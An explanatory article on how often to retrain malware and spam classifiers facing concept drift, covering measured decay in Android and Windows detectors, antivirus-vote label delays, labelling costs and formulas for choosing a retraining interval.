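# How often to retrain classifiers that face adversaries when labels are costly

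## Why do classifiers that face adversaries go out of date, and why is retraining the usual remedy?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Security teams use classifiers to separate malicious software (malware) from harmless programs, spam from wanted mail, fraudulent payments from honest ones, and attempts to misuse a language model from ordinary requests. Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the sorting rule from examples that people have already labeled with the right category. Their accuracy falls over time because attackers change their methods and because ordinary software, mail and spending change too. Retraining on recent examples usually restores accuracy, but those examples need correct labels, which often take scarce expert time and arrive late. Whoever runs a classifier therefore has to decide how often retraining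 is worth the effort.

### From labelled examples to a decision

Each training example consists of a list of features and a label. For an Android app, the features might be the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. The label is "malicious" or "benign" (harmless). The training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until malicious examples tend to get high scores and benign ones low scores. The trained classifier then scores each new app and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms.

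Suppose a classifier scans 10,000 apps, 1,000 of them malicious:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Benign (9,000) | 90 | 8,910 |

Recall, the share of malicious apps that the classifier catches, is 900/1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate, the share of benign apps that it wrongly flags, is 90/9,000, or 1%. Precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, is 900/990, or about 91%. Researchers often combine recall and precision into the F1 score, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 0.90.

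The F1 score can fall even when a classifier has not decayed, because it depends on the share of apps that are malicious. If the same 9,000 benign apps came with only 100 malicious ones, a classifier working exactly as well as before would catch 90 of them and still raise 90 false alarms. Precision would drop to 50% and F1 to 0.64.

### What changes, and how fast

Training works on the assumption that new examples will come from the same source as the old ones. When they do not, the result is concept drift. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define it as any difference between two points in time in the joint distribution p(X, y), where X stands for an example's features and y for its label. Some writers keep the term for changes in the relation between features and label, but security researchers mostly use it in the broad sense. The parts of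 that distribution hang together through Bayes' theorem:

p(y|X) = p(y) × p(X|y) / p(X)

The left-hand side is what a classifier tries to estimate, the probability of each label given the features. Three things can change.

The distribution of inputs, p(X), can change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, point to Anubis, a type of Android malware that steals banking details by drawing false screens over real apps, and that spread as people took up mobile payments and cryptocurrency. A classifier trained before then had no similar examples to learn from. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, note that researchers also call this "virtual" drift, since the correct boundary between the classes has not moved. It can still cause errors, because a learned boundary only approximates the correct one, and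 is most accurate where the training examples lay.

The share of malicious cases, p(y), can change too. Suppose a phrase is ten times as common in spam as in wanted mail. If a tenth of all mail is spam, a message with that phrase has a 53% chance of being spam. If a spam campaign raises the share to half, the chance rises to 91%. A threshold that suited the old share is wrong for the new one, even though spam and wanted mail each look the same as before.

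Finally, the relation of input to label, p(y|X), can itself change. Han and colleagues describe AnserverBot, whose makers repackaged legitimate paid apps with a malicious payload and disguised it with a benign-looking package name. Once enough malware does this, such a name is no longer evidence that an app is safe. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) counts how many features stay linked to the same class from one period to the next and how many switch to the other class. Detection tended to be better in periods when more features stayed linked to the same class.

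The three seldom occur alone because, as *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) points out, the terms of the formula are linked, so a change in one forces a change in at least one other.

Drift can be abrupt or gradual. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a Windows malware detector on files from early 2017 and found that its F1 score fell by 17% after January 2018 and stayed down. Part of this abrupt drop is artificial, because the people who compiled the dataset deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 portion. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) examined an Android dataset with gradual drift, in which new malware families (groups of samples that share code or behaviour) steadily displaced older ones between 2015 and 2018. Drift can also recur. Chow and colleagues' industrial partners confirmed that they still see old malware in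 circulation years after it first appeared, which is a reason not to discard old training examples too quickly.

### What an adversary adds

Classifiers that face adversaries go out of date because malware authors and spammers deliberately change their attacks to evade detection. A model of grocery sales also goes out of date when shoppers' habits change, but shoppers aren't trying to make it wrong. Malware authors and spammers can test a new product against the available detectors before releasing it, alter whatever was detected, and repeat until it passes. Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama, in *An overview of concept drift applications*, treat spam filtering and intrusion detection as the clearest cases of drift because adversaries know that the defender's model adapts, and try to change in response. The malicious examples that reach a deployed classifier have therefore been selected to exploit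 its weak points, and are not a random sample of possible attacks.

Attackers concentrate on changing whatever the detectors measure. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) observed in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* that malware authors mostly scramble the static properties of their programs, those that can be read without running the code, because detectors have historically relied on them. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) cite a more recent case in *LAMDA*, the Android trojan SoumniBot, which garbles its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Static detectors take many of their features from this file.

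*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls drift "performative" when a model's own predictions cause it. If much of the drift in security is performative, its speed depends partly on how good the classifier is, so how fast last year's classifier decayed is only a rough guide to how fast the next one will.

Drift also has causes unrelated to adversaries. Singh and colleagues list some, such as new compilers, new libraries and added functionality, which affect benign programs just as much. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared Android apps from each year up to 2025 with those of 2013 and found that the benign apps had drifted more than the malware. The gap was widest in features drawn from call graphs, which record how parts of a program call one another. Changes in Android itself and in how developers build apps are the likely reason.

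### How large is the decay?

The first attempt to measure drift in malware found almost none. Singh and colleagues took more than 3,500 samples from three Windows malware families, spread over several years, and compared early samples with later ones by their pairs of consecutive machine instructions. They expected similarity to decline with time, but it stayed flat. Retraining also made little difference. A decision tree trained on the older samples scored 99.78% accuracy, and one trained on the newer samples scored 99.69%. The researchers attributed these results to attackers who kept changing the packer, an outer layer that encrypts or compresses a program, but left the malicious logic inside much the same. An antivirus company had already removed that layer from the samples.

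The study's authors rightly warned against generalising from it. In one malware family, 795 samples had the same creation time to the second, which suggests that a kit was producing near-copies. The benign files were Windows system libraries, which are easy to tell apart from malware. The idea still worth taking from the study is that some features age much more slowly than others.

Later measurements look very different. Haque and colleagues built LAMDA, a collection of 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 (2015 is missing), about 37% of them malicious. They trained four common kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, kept back the last month of each year as a test without drift, and then applied the unchanged classifiers to later years. A classifier of this sort, trained once and never updated, is a static model. These are the results for LightGBM, a widely used method that combines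 many decision trees:

| Test apps | Recall | False positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013–14 | 98.3% | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| 2016–17 | 49.5% | 1.9% | 0.59 |
| 2018–25 | 35.9% | 1.3% | 0.47 |

By the later years the classifier missed nearly two thirds of the malware, while its false alarms became rarer. An operator who watched only for complaints about wrongly blocked apps would not have noticed the problem. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the misses, but not all, because the classifier had also become worse at ranking malicious apps above benign ones. The probability that it scored a random malicious app higher than a random benign one fell from above 99% to 74% in 2016–17 and was 78% after that.

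Haque and colleagues attribute the low false positive rate to the steadier behaviour of benign apps, which seems to conflict with the benign drift in McNdroid. Both can be true, because benign apps may change a great deal without coming to resemble the malware of 2013. A classifier that has learned to recognise old malware will tend to give a low score to any unfamiliar app, whether or not it is harmful.

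The F1 column should be read with more caution than the recall column because F1 depends on the proportion of malicious apps. The collection has 41,648 malicious apps for 2022 but only 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025, with more than 44,000 benign apps in each year. At those proportions, even a classifier that had kept its original recall and false positive rate would score an F1 below 0.04 in 2025. The proportions do not distort recall, although the 2025 figure is based on only 23 malicious apps. The averages also do not show that the scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022, and dropped again after 2023.

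McNdroid, from an overlapping team and the same public archive of apps, reports a similar decline using 858,859 apps and training data from 2013 alone. With static features, LightGBM's F1 score fell from 0.92 on apps from 2014 to 0.40 on those from 2016–17 and 0.36 on those from 2018 onwards. Features recorded while the app runs and features from call graphs did no better. Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner (2023) reported a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

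LAMDA shows that a static model can decay badly, but results from Chow and colleagues suggest that such numbers don't transfer very far to other detectors, so each operator has to measure the rate of decay on their own traffic. Chow and colleagues trained the same classifiers on different years of one dataset and tested each on the following year. The F1 summary for Drebin, a well-known detector, ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 depending only on the starting year. The labelling rule also affected the results. Researchers usually call an app malicious when some minimum number of antivirus engines flag it. When Chow and colleagues lowered that minimum from 15 to 2, which lets in less obvious malware, their best detector's summary score for the last 18 months of the test fell from 0.84 to 0.68. The source of the apps mattered too. When they trained Drebin on apps from the Google Play store, its F1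 score was 0.78 within Google Play but 0.27 on apps from other stores, with no deliberate gap in time.

### Do fresh examples suffice?

Retraining can mean fitting the classifier to new examples while keeping the same list of features. It can also mean rebuilding that list, which takes more work but can add features such as a software library that did not exist when the original classifier shipped.

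Chen and colleagues tested whether choosing new features at each retraining is worth the extra work. They took about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, a tenth of them malicious, and chose 20,000 features from the first three months. One classifier was never updated. A second was retrained every month on the latest three months of apps with the original features, and a third was retrained the same way but with a new set of 20,000 features each time. The classifier that was never updated got worse over time. The other two kept high and almost identical F1 scores to the end, though the one with the original features did slightly better in the later years.

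This happened even though the number of features ever seen grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any recent app, but these were enough as long as the classifier could relearn what they indicated. The experiment had the same result on Windows files from 2017 and 2018. New features helped only when the labels used for updating were unreliable. So for most purposes, labelled examples are the scarce resource. The study assumed a correct label for every app in the training window, known as full labelling, which few organisations can afford.

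### Why retraining is the default

Other ways to resist drift include choosing features that age slowly and having a neural network learn a more robust representation of each app. Han and colleagues accept that such representations reduce the effect of superficial edits, but argue that they also go out of date once the underlying distribution changes. Another approach is to combine several views of the same app. In McNdroid, this raised LightGBM's F1 score on the later years from 0.36 to 0.48, but the detector was still poor.

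*Moirae* (2026), the most interesting alternative to retraining, uses a group of language-model agents to judge apps by their behaviour, with no training on labelled malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011–2016 fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026), a similar system, kept its F1 score above 0.84 over five years. However, Moirae's recall had fallen to about 77% by 2021, because some malware did nothing malicious while the system was monitoring it. And since Moirae dates from 2026, its language models were almost certainly trained on text about the malware of 2017–2021, so the test does not show how well it would detect malware that appeared after their training.

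Retraining is the usual remedy because it works with any detector that an organisation already runs and needs no theory of how the attackers will move next, since the classifier learns their new behaviour from new examples. It does need labels, and the main policies differ in how they use them. Periodic retraining updates the classifier at fixed intervals, such as every month, whether or not anyone has seen drift. Drift-triggered retraining updates it only when a drift detector raises an alarm. A drift detector is a statistical test or model that monitors the incoming data or the classifier's errors. Selective retraining updates the classifier with a chosen part of the new data, which saves expert time if people label only that part.

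## What does a label cost, and does retraining more often need more of them?

A label for a malware classifier can come from an expert who analyzes the file or from the combined verdicts of many antivirus products. In other fields, labels come from other sources, such as bank customers who dispute a payment. Expert labels are usually accurate but scarce. Antivirus verdicts are cheap, but for new malware they are often wrong at first and improve over weeks or months. The cost of frequent retraining depends mostly on which of these labels it needs and how soon.

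### Experts and antivirus votes

Experts cannot label everything. Microsoft (2025) reported 4.5 million "net new malware file blocks" a day for the year to June 2025, and Microsoft (2026) reported about 4.7 million a day for the following year. Nobody had to label all these files by hand, because the company's products had already recognised them. But if all of Microsoft's 34,000 security engineers had checked the 4.5 million by hand, each would have had about 130 files a day.

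An operator has to time its own analysts to learn how many files they can label. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) puts the capacity of an average company at 80 a day, but the paper it credits for that estimate, *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015), used 80 reviews a day as a setting in a simulation with no human reviewers. To imitate a reviewer, the program looked up the verdict that antivirus engines had reached at least eight months after the file first appeared. The simulation showed what review budget was useful on that paper's data, not how fast people work. Automatic analysis is limited too. Sandboxes, isolated machines that run a file and record what it does, cannot keep up with daily submissions, according to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025).

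Most researchers therefore turn to VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file through more than 70 antivirus engines and returns each engine's verdict. As *Maat* (2020) points out, VirusTotal leaves users to set their own threshold for calling a file malicious, for example four malicious verdicts. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, surveyed 115 papers that used the service. Of these, 50 labeled a file malicious if at least one engine did, and 104 relied on one snapshot of the verdicts.

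To see how much a snapshot can mislead, Zhu and colleagues had 14,423 new Windows files rescanned daily for more than a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines. Individual engines were very unstable. More than half of all verdict changes reversed within a day or so, and only 9% of the files had no verdict changes after day 50. Labels that combined the engines' verdicts were much steadier. With a threshold of one malicious verdict, 42% of the files changed label at some point, but with a threshold of two, only 3% did.

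A steady label can still be wrong. The same researchers disguised known ransomware to make 120 new malicious files and collected 236 harmless ones. Thresholds below 15 worked well when the harmless files were ordinary programs. But software companies also scramble their code to protect it from copying, and when the harmless files were scrambled, it was hard to get precision above 90% without missing about half of the malware. Some engines also gave nearly identical verdicts, so ten votes may represent far fewer independent verdicts. All 120 malicious files descended from four ransomware programs, so the exact error rates may not hold for other malware.

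The set of antivirus engines that vote on a label also changes. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compared reports on the same apps from September and November 2019. By November, VirusTotal had removed some engines from the reports on two malicious apps that those engines had correctly recognised, which changed the accuracy of every voting threshold.

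### What late labels do to a classifier

*Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that antivirus engines took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two collections of malware. An industry study that Miller and colleagues cite found faster detection, with 66% of malware detected within a day and 93% within a month. The slow cases matter most for training a classifier, because they are the malware that existing products miss.

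Early verdicts also err mainly by missing malware. Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, Miller and colleagues found that 29.6% gained at least five malicious verdicts between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost that many. This is compatible with the steady labels that Zhu and colleagues found, since a file that goes from 20 to 30 malicious verdicts does not cross a threshold of two. If a classifier trains on first-day verdicts, some of the newest malware in its training data will therefore be labeled harmless.

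Miller and colleagues measured how much damage this does. They took 1.1 million Windows files that users had sent to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, and retrained a classifier every week. With the labels available at the time, its recall was 72% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. With the labels that the same files eventually received, it was 91%. Neither the files nor the schedule had changed, so late and missing labels alone accounted for the 19 points. The researchers then varied the delay, this time at a false positive rate of 1%:

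| When the training program gets the final label | Recall |
|---|---|
| Never, only the verdicts available at the time | 76% |
| Four weeks after the file appears | 80% |
| One week after the file appears | 84% |
| At once | 92% |

Simulated experts recovered most of the loss. At the 0.5% false positive rate, ten reviews a day raised recall from 72% to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%. The dataset averaged about 1,200 new files a day, so 80 reviews covered roughly one in fifteen. These reviewers never made mistakes. When Miller and colleagues simulated reviewers who recognised 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of harmless files as malware, recall fell from 89% to 82%. That erased about two fifths of the gain from perfect reviewers, though they call their system robust to such errors.

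### Four costs of keeping a classifier current

People often speak of "the cost of retraining" as if it were one sum. It has at least four parts, and they grow for different reasons:

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Computing and release | The number of retrainings |
| Labels for training | The amount of new data that people choose to label |
| Labels for testing a new version | The number of versions and the precision of the test |
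| Labels for noticing drift | The time in operation and how soon the operator wants to know |

Computing is usually the smallest concern for malware classifiers of this type. Miller and colleagues extracted the features of all 1.1 million files, trained on them and made predictions in ten hours on a cluster with 40 processor cores. Feature extraction can take far longer, and Pendlebury and colleagues estimated up to three years for an archive of more than 8.5 million Android apps on their three servers. But a team extracts features only once per file, however often it retrains, and a classifier in use needs them anyway to score the file. Releasing an updated classifier takes engineers' time, and a bad update can block customers' legitimate software.

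Detecting drift requires labels only if the detector monitors the classifier's errors. A detector can monitor the incoming files without labels, but this does not show whether a change in the files has made the classifier worse.

### When does frequency use up labels?

Suppose analysts label 1,000 files a week, or 52,000 a year, regardless of how often their team retrains the classifier. A team that retrains weekly then pays for as many labels as a team that retrains once a year. The yearly team gets less out of them, because the average label sits unused for six months.

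Miller and colleagues kept the budget at about 80 reviews a day and changed only the interval between retrainings. Shorter intervals improved detection without extra reviews, with the benefit starting to level off at around two weeks. The two-week figure comes from one simple classifier on Windows malware from 2013 and 2014, and other detectors may level off at a different interval.

Retraining more often takes more labels if each update requires a minimum number of new ones. A team that requires 2,000 new labels for each update needs 24,000 a year to retrain monthly and 104,000 to retrain weekly. Such a minimum makes most sense when the classifier trains only on the new batch. If it trains on old and new examples together, even a small batch can be worth adding.

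Retraining more often can also raise the price of labels without increasing their number. A weekly schedule that relies on antivirus votes uses labels that have had only a few days to mature. The operator can accept the resulting errors or pay experts to examine files that the votes would have settled for free a month later.

The largest extra demand usually comes from testing.

### How many labels does a test need?

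An operator may want to check that a new version wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of harmless files. At exactly that rate, a test needs 10 / 0.001 = 10,000 labelled harmless files to produce about ten false positives. A count of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18% (a 95% confidence interval), so this test could not reliably distinguish an acceptable version from one that wrongly flags 0.15% of harmless files.

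Recall is harder to measure because malware is rare in ordinary traffic. If 1% of files are malicious, finding 200 malicious ones means labeling about 200 / 0.01 = 20,000 random files. Even then, if recall is 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

The total for a year can be written as

labels per year = max(c, r × b) + r × t + m

where c is the number of training labels that the team collects anyway, r the number of retrainings, b the minimum fresh batch, t the number of test labels for each version, and m the number of labels for noticing drift. If b and t are zero, the frequency r drops out. Now let the team collect 52,000 training labels, need only 500 fresh ones per update, and label 20,000 random files to test each version. Leaving out labels for drift, yearly retraining takes 72,000 labels, monthly 292,000 and weekly almost 1.1 million. The training labels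 are the same 52,000 in each case.

Few teams would pay that, but finding false positives costs much less than the calculation suggests, because only flagged files can be false positives. Among 10,100 random files with 1% malware, a classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about 100. An expert who checks those 100 will find the ten or so false positives. Calculating the rate also requires the number of benign files in the sample, but the few malware files that the classifier missed hardly change that number. This shortcut doesn't work for misses, because they are scattered among the 10,000 files that the classifier let through.

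Testing also needs fewer labels if the operator only wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. If the two versions agree on a file, they are both right or both wrong, so the operator only needs to label the files on which they disagree. If they disagree on 2% of 20,000 files, 400 labels are enough to compare them on that sample. This doesn't measure either version's recall, so a team might use it for weekly releases and run the full test once or twice a year.

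A random sample can also serve twice, first to test a new version and then to train the next one. Files labelled selectively for training cannot simply be reused for testing. If people label the files the classifier is least certain about, those files are harder than average, so the classifier will do worse on them than on ordinary traffic.

Early antivirus votes make poor test labels. In the data of Miller and colleagues, 6,873 files that no engine flagged when they first appeared turned out to be malicious. The classifier with 80 reviews a day caught 44% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. A test based on first-day votes would have counted those roughly 3,000 correct detections as false positives.

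### TESSERACT: comparing policies by performance and cost

By 2018, researchers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues argued that such scores were often the product of unrealistic tests, and proposed three rules for better ones:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data. Otherwise the classifier learns from the future.
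- Within each test period, the malicious and benign apps must come from the same dates. If all the malware is older, a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they use a recently added system function.
- The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use. For Android the researchers chose 10%, from estimates that ranged between 6% and 18.8%. The share in the training data may differ.

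They applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps, training on those from 2014 and testing on those from 2015 and 2016. Drebin's F1 score fell to 0.58, from 0.91 in a conventional test that mixed apps from all three years at random. The score for MaMaDroid, a detector that models the order in which an app calls system functions, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

To summarise performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT):

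AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x<sub>k+1</sub>) + f(x<sub>k</sub>)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f is a measure such as the F1 score, x<sub>k</sub> is the k-th test period and N is the number of periods. The formula averages the scores of each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results. F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in three successive months give (0.85 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.725. A classifier that was perfect in every period would score 1.

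The researchers then compared ways to slow the decay. With full labelling, the classifier retrained every month on all new apps. With selective labelling, it retrained every month after adding only the apps about which it had been least certain. With rejection, it was never retrained, but put apps on which its confidence was low into quarantine for a person to examine. These are the results over the 24 test months, with 10% malware in the initial training data:

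| Policy | Apps labelled | Apps in quarantine (Drebin / MaMaDroid) | AUT of F1, Drebin | AUT of F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Rejection | 0 | 10,283 / 3,595 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Selective labelling, 1% | 709 | 0 / 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Selective labelling, 5% | 3,589 | 0 / 0 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Selective labelling, 10% | 7,189 | 0 / 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Selective labelling, 25% | 17,989 | 0 / 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
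| Full labelling | 71,988 | 0 / 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first labels were by far the most valuable. Labelling 1% of the apps, or about 30 a month, gave Drebin more than half of the improvement that came from labelling everything, and labelling 10% gave both detectors over 90% of it. Miller and colleagues had already found diminishing returns on Windows files, though performance rose more slowly with the first labels. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained monthly and varied the number of labels, while Miller and colleagues also tested different retraining intervals with the number of labels fixed.

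Rejection adds nothing to the label count, but somebody still has to examine the quarantined apps. For Drebin, it left 10,283 apps waiting and achieved about the same score as 709 labels did. It made MaMaDroid slightly worse. Raising the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data to 50% improved the static model's score from 0.32 to 0.53 and required no human work.

The scores for retraining are probably too high. The rules put the apps in chronological order but not their labels, and the monthly updates used antivirus verdicts that had already matured. Miller and colleagues had found that this alone could add 19 points to recall. Pendlebury and colleagues also left out apps with one to three malicious verdicts, about 13% of the archive, which are the doubtful cases an expert would spend time on. The 1% policy trained on only 709 new labels, but the researchers needed labels for all the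 test apps to measure how well it worked, so an operator with 30 labels a month could not have computed its score.

Later work confirmed the decay but weakened the case for summarizing it in a single number. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), tested Drebin and a neural network with the same features on four years of apps. Their AUT scores were 0.50 and 0.49, against 0.85 and 0.84 in tests that ignored time. Despite these similar scores, the neural network did better in the second year and Drebin in the third. Drebin's score over three-month windows was 0.75 at the start and 0.14 at the end, a difference that matters for deciding when to retrain.

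Chow and colleagues showed that a dataset can satisfy all three rules and still give misleading results. They compared two such datasets covering the same years, and all five detectors they tested scored consistently higher on one than on the other. The problem is partly with the dates. Pendlebury and colleagues dated each app by a timestamp inside its code file, which matched the date of first submission to VirusTotal in a check of 25,000 apps. But malware authors can easily change that timestamp, and Android's development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Chow and colleagues found that VirusTotal's dates were a poor guide to when apps reached Google Play, and they recommend using the store's own upload dates instead. Wrong dates change which apps count as new in the test, and therefore how much fresh labels appear to help.

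## How can one calculate whether another retraining is worth its cost?

An update is worth its cost if the errors it prevents would have cost more. That depends on how fast the classifier decays, how many cases it handles, and what errors and updates cost. Two simple models, neither taken from the published literature, show how these quantities combine.

### Balancing updates against errors

Suppose that a classifier's error rate grows by d a month after each training. It handles N cases a month, each error costs e, and each update costs c, including any labels that the team needs only because of the update. Retraining every t months then costs c/t a month. The extra error rate climbs from zero to dt before each update, so it averages dt/2, and the total is

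monthly cost = c/t + eNdt/2

This leaves out the errors that even a fresh classifier makes, since they occur on any schedule. A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where the two are equal:

t = √(2c / (eNd))

If a classifier handles 100,000 cases a month, each error costs $10, the error rate grows by two percentage points a month (d = 0.02) and each update costs $10,000, the best interval between updates is one month. If each update costs $40,000, the best interval is two months, so the cost of an update has to quadruple before it makes sense to retrain half as often.

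The formula also works with rough estimates. An operator who retrains at k times the best interval pays (k + 1/k)/2 times the lowest possible cost, so retraining twice or half as often as is optimal costs 25% extra. An operator would have to misjudge e, N, d or c by a factor of four to miss the best interval by that much.

N and d have to describe the same cases. If d is the monthly loss of recall, N is the number of malicious files, not all files. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious files a month, recall falls by two points a month, and each update costs $10,000. Monthly retraining is then right if each missed file costs $1,000.

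Labels for testing may make up much of c. A thorough test of recall can require labelling 20,000 randomly chosen files, which costs $40,000 at $2 each. That is enough to lengthen the best interval in the first example to two months. Labelling only 400 files on which the old and new versions disagree costs $800. If that were the whole cost of an update, the best interval would be about nine days.

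### When the supply of labels is fixed

Now suppose that updates are free, but the team gets only B labels a month and trains each version on the labels collected since the last one. Frequent updates then mean small training sets. The error due to a small training set often shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it is about a/√(Bt), where the constant a depends on how hard the task is. Staleness adds to this. The labels are t/2 months old on average when training takes place, and the cases that the classifier then judges arrive another t/2 months later on average. That makes a gap of t months, so

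error ≈ a/√(Bt) + dt

which is lowest at

t = (a / (2d√B))<sup>2/3</sup>

With a = 1 and d = 0.02, the best interval is about 0.86 months for a team with 1,000 labels a month and 1.84 months for a team with 100. The team with fewer labels also has a higher error, about 11% compared with 5%. Scarce labels can therefore justify retraining less often, even when retraining itself is free.

In both models, error grows linearly over time. If drift is abrupt, retraining before the jump gains nothing and each day of delay after it adds many errors, so no fixed interval is right. Decay can also slow down, as in the LAMDA collection, where most of the loss of recall came in the first few years. If the error levels off, an expensive enough update may never save as much as it costs, but the square-root formula always gives some interval.

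The second model also discards old labels. If those labels are still informative, the team can add each small batch to the labels it already has, and the main argument for waiting no longer applies.

If attackers respond to updates, d depends partly on the retraining schedule, so a rate measured under yearly retraining may not hold under weekly retraining.

### Measuring what an update gains

Some published methods replace the assumed rate of decay with a measurement. Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, treat each update as an investment. The operator keeps the old version running alongside the new one until the next update. The gain is the old version's total loss over that period minus the new version's, and

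return on investment = gain / cost of the update

The cost has four parts: computing, predictions delayed by the update, labels, and moving data. The researchers tested the method on eight months of records from a chemical reactor, where a model estimated the activity of a catalyst from 13 measurements. They compared update intervals from 1 to 240 readings. Updating after every reading gave the lowest error, but updating every 54 readings gave the highest return on investment.

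They counted only computing costs in this test and set the price of labels to zero, because in tasks such as weather or sales forecasting the true values become known on their own. Yet the same paper describes true values as often the main limiting resource in chemical plants, where laboratory staff obtain them by hand. Charging a high price for labels could have made frequent updates look better. Every schedule in the test used every label, so the price would have added the same sum to the cost of each, and differences in computing costs would have mattered less.

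The ratio of gain to cost can favor the less valuable update. An update that costs $1,000 and saves $5,000 has a ratio of 5 and leaves the operator $4,000 better off. A more thorough update that costs $10,000 and saves $30,000 has a ratio of only 3 but leaves the operator $20,000 better off. An operator choosing between schedules should therefore compare gain minus cost, with both in the same unit.

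Return on investment becomes known only after the update. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, estimate the cost of keeping the old version before deciding. Their algorithm, CARA, distinguishes labelled data from queries, the unlabelled cases that the classifier has to judge. For a query q, the staleness cost is

ψ(q) = average of sim(q, x) × ℓ(x) over the labelled examples x

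Here ℓ(x) is 1 if the old version gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The similarity sim(q, x) is close to 1 when the two cases are nearly identical and close to 0 when they are very different. An error therefore counts only if it lies near the cases that users submit. If the prices of studio flats change but a firm's customers ask only about mansions, the firm gains little from retraining its price model. CARA then subtracts the same quantity calculated with the data from the time of training, so only the increase counts.

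The administrator expresses the cost of retraining in misclassifications, for instance by equating five seconds of training with 150 misclassifications. CARA can retrain when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, when the accumulated staleness cost passes one, or at a fixed interval. It chooses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest total cost on past data.

In a test on Australian electricity prices, the threshold version of CARA cost on average 8% more than the best schedule in hindsight, never retraining cost 17% more, and ADWIN, a common drift detector that ignores costs, cost 286% more. ADWIN cost so much because it called for 20 retrainings, while CARA made two or three. ADWIN got 72% of queries right and CARA 68%, but the extra accuracy wasn't worth the retraining cost set in the experiment.

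CARA's estimate of staleness cost is least reliable for the attacks that most call for an update. A new kind of malware may resemble none of the labelled examples. Its similarity to all of them is then close to zero, and so is its estimated staleness cost, even if the classifier misses it every time.

### Looking beyond the next update

An update made today affects whether another one will be worthwhile next month. Liebman, Zavesky and Stone (2018), in *A Stitch in Time*, capture this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which each action brings a reward and changes the situation in which the next choice takes place. The situation, or state, consists of the current model and the new data. There are three actions: keep the model, adapt it by averaging it with one fitted to new data, or retrain from scratch. The best action is the one with the highest

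reward now + 0.95 × value of the next state

where a state's value is the total reward to expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The researchers' program finds these values by starting from a guess and recalculating until the numbers settle.

In the experiments, each correctly handled request added 10 points and each training sample subtracted 5. Adapting took half as many samples as retraining. Over 30 steps, this approach scored higher than seven simpler policies on artificial data, records of people's favourite songs and customer-service chats. It assumed that the data drift at random, which describes attackers poorly. The point values also don't suit malware detection, where an expert's label costs far more than half the value of one correct decision about an ordinary file.

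Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, also look several periods ahead, but for an operator with only a handful of past versions to learn from. Over T periods, the total cost of a schedule is

C = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in the T periods)

with α = c/(eN). Since eN is the cost of getting every case in a period wrong, α expresses the price of an update as a share of that worst case. In the first example above, α is $10,000 / ($10 × 100,000) = 0.01. An update then pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by one percentage point for one month, or by half a point for two. In these terms, the square-root formula is t = √(2α/d).

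The paper also gives an upper limit on r, the number of retrainings in the cheapest schedule:

r ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the largest difference in error, on the same data, between two versions of the classifier trained one period apart. If the limit is below 1, the researchers advise against any retraining.

This limit is too strict. In an example with a single period and α = 0.2, the old version would have an error of 0.5 and a new one 0.2. Retraining costs 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and keeping the old version costs 0.5, so retraining is better. But L is 0.3, so the formula gives 1 − √(0.2/0.3) = 0.18, which rules out retraining.

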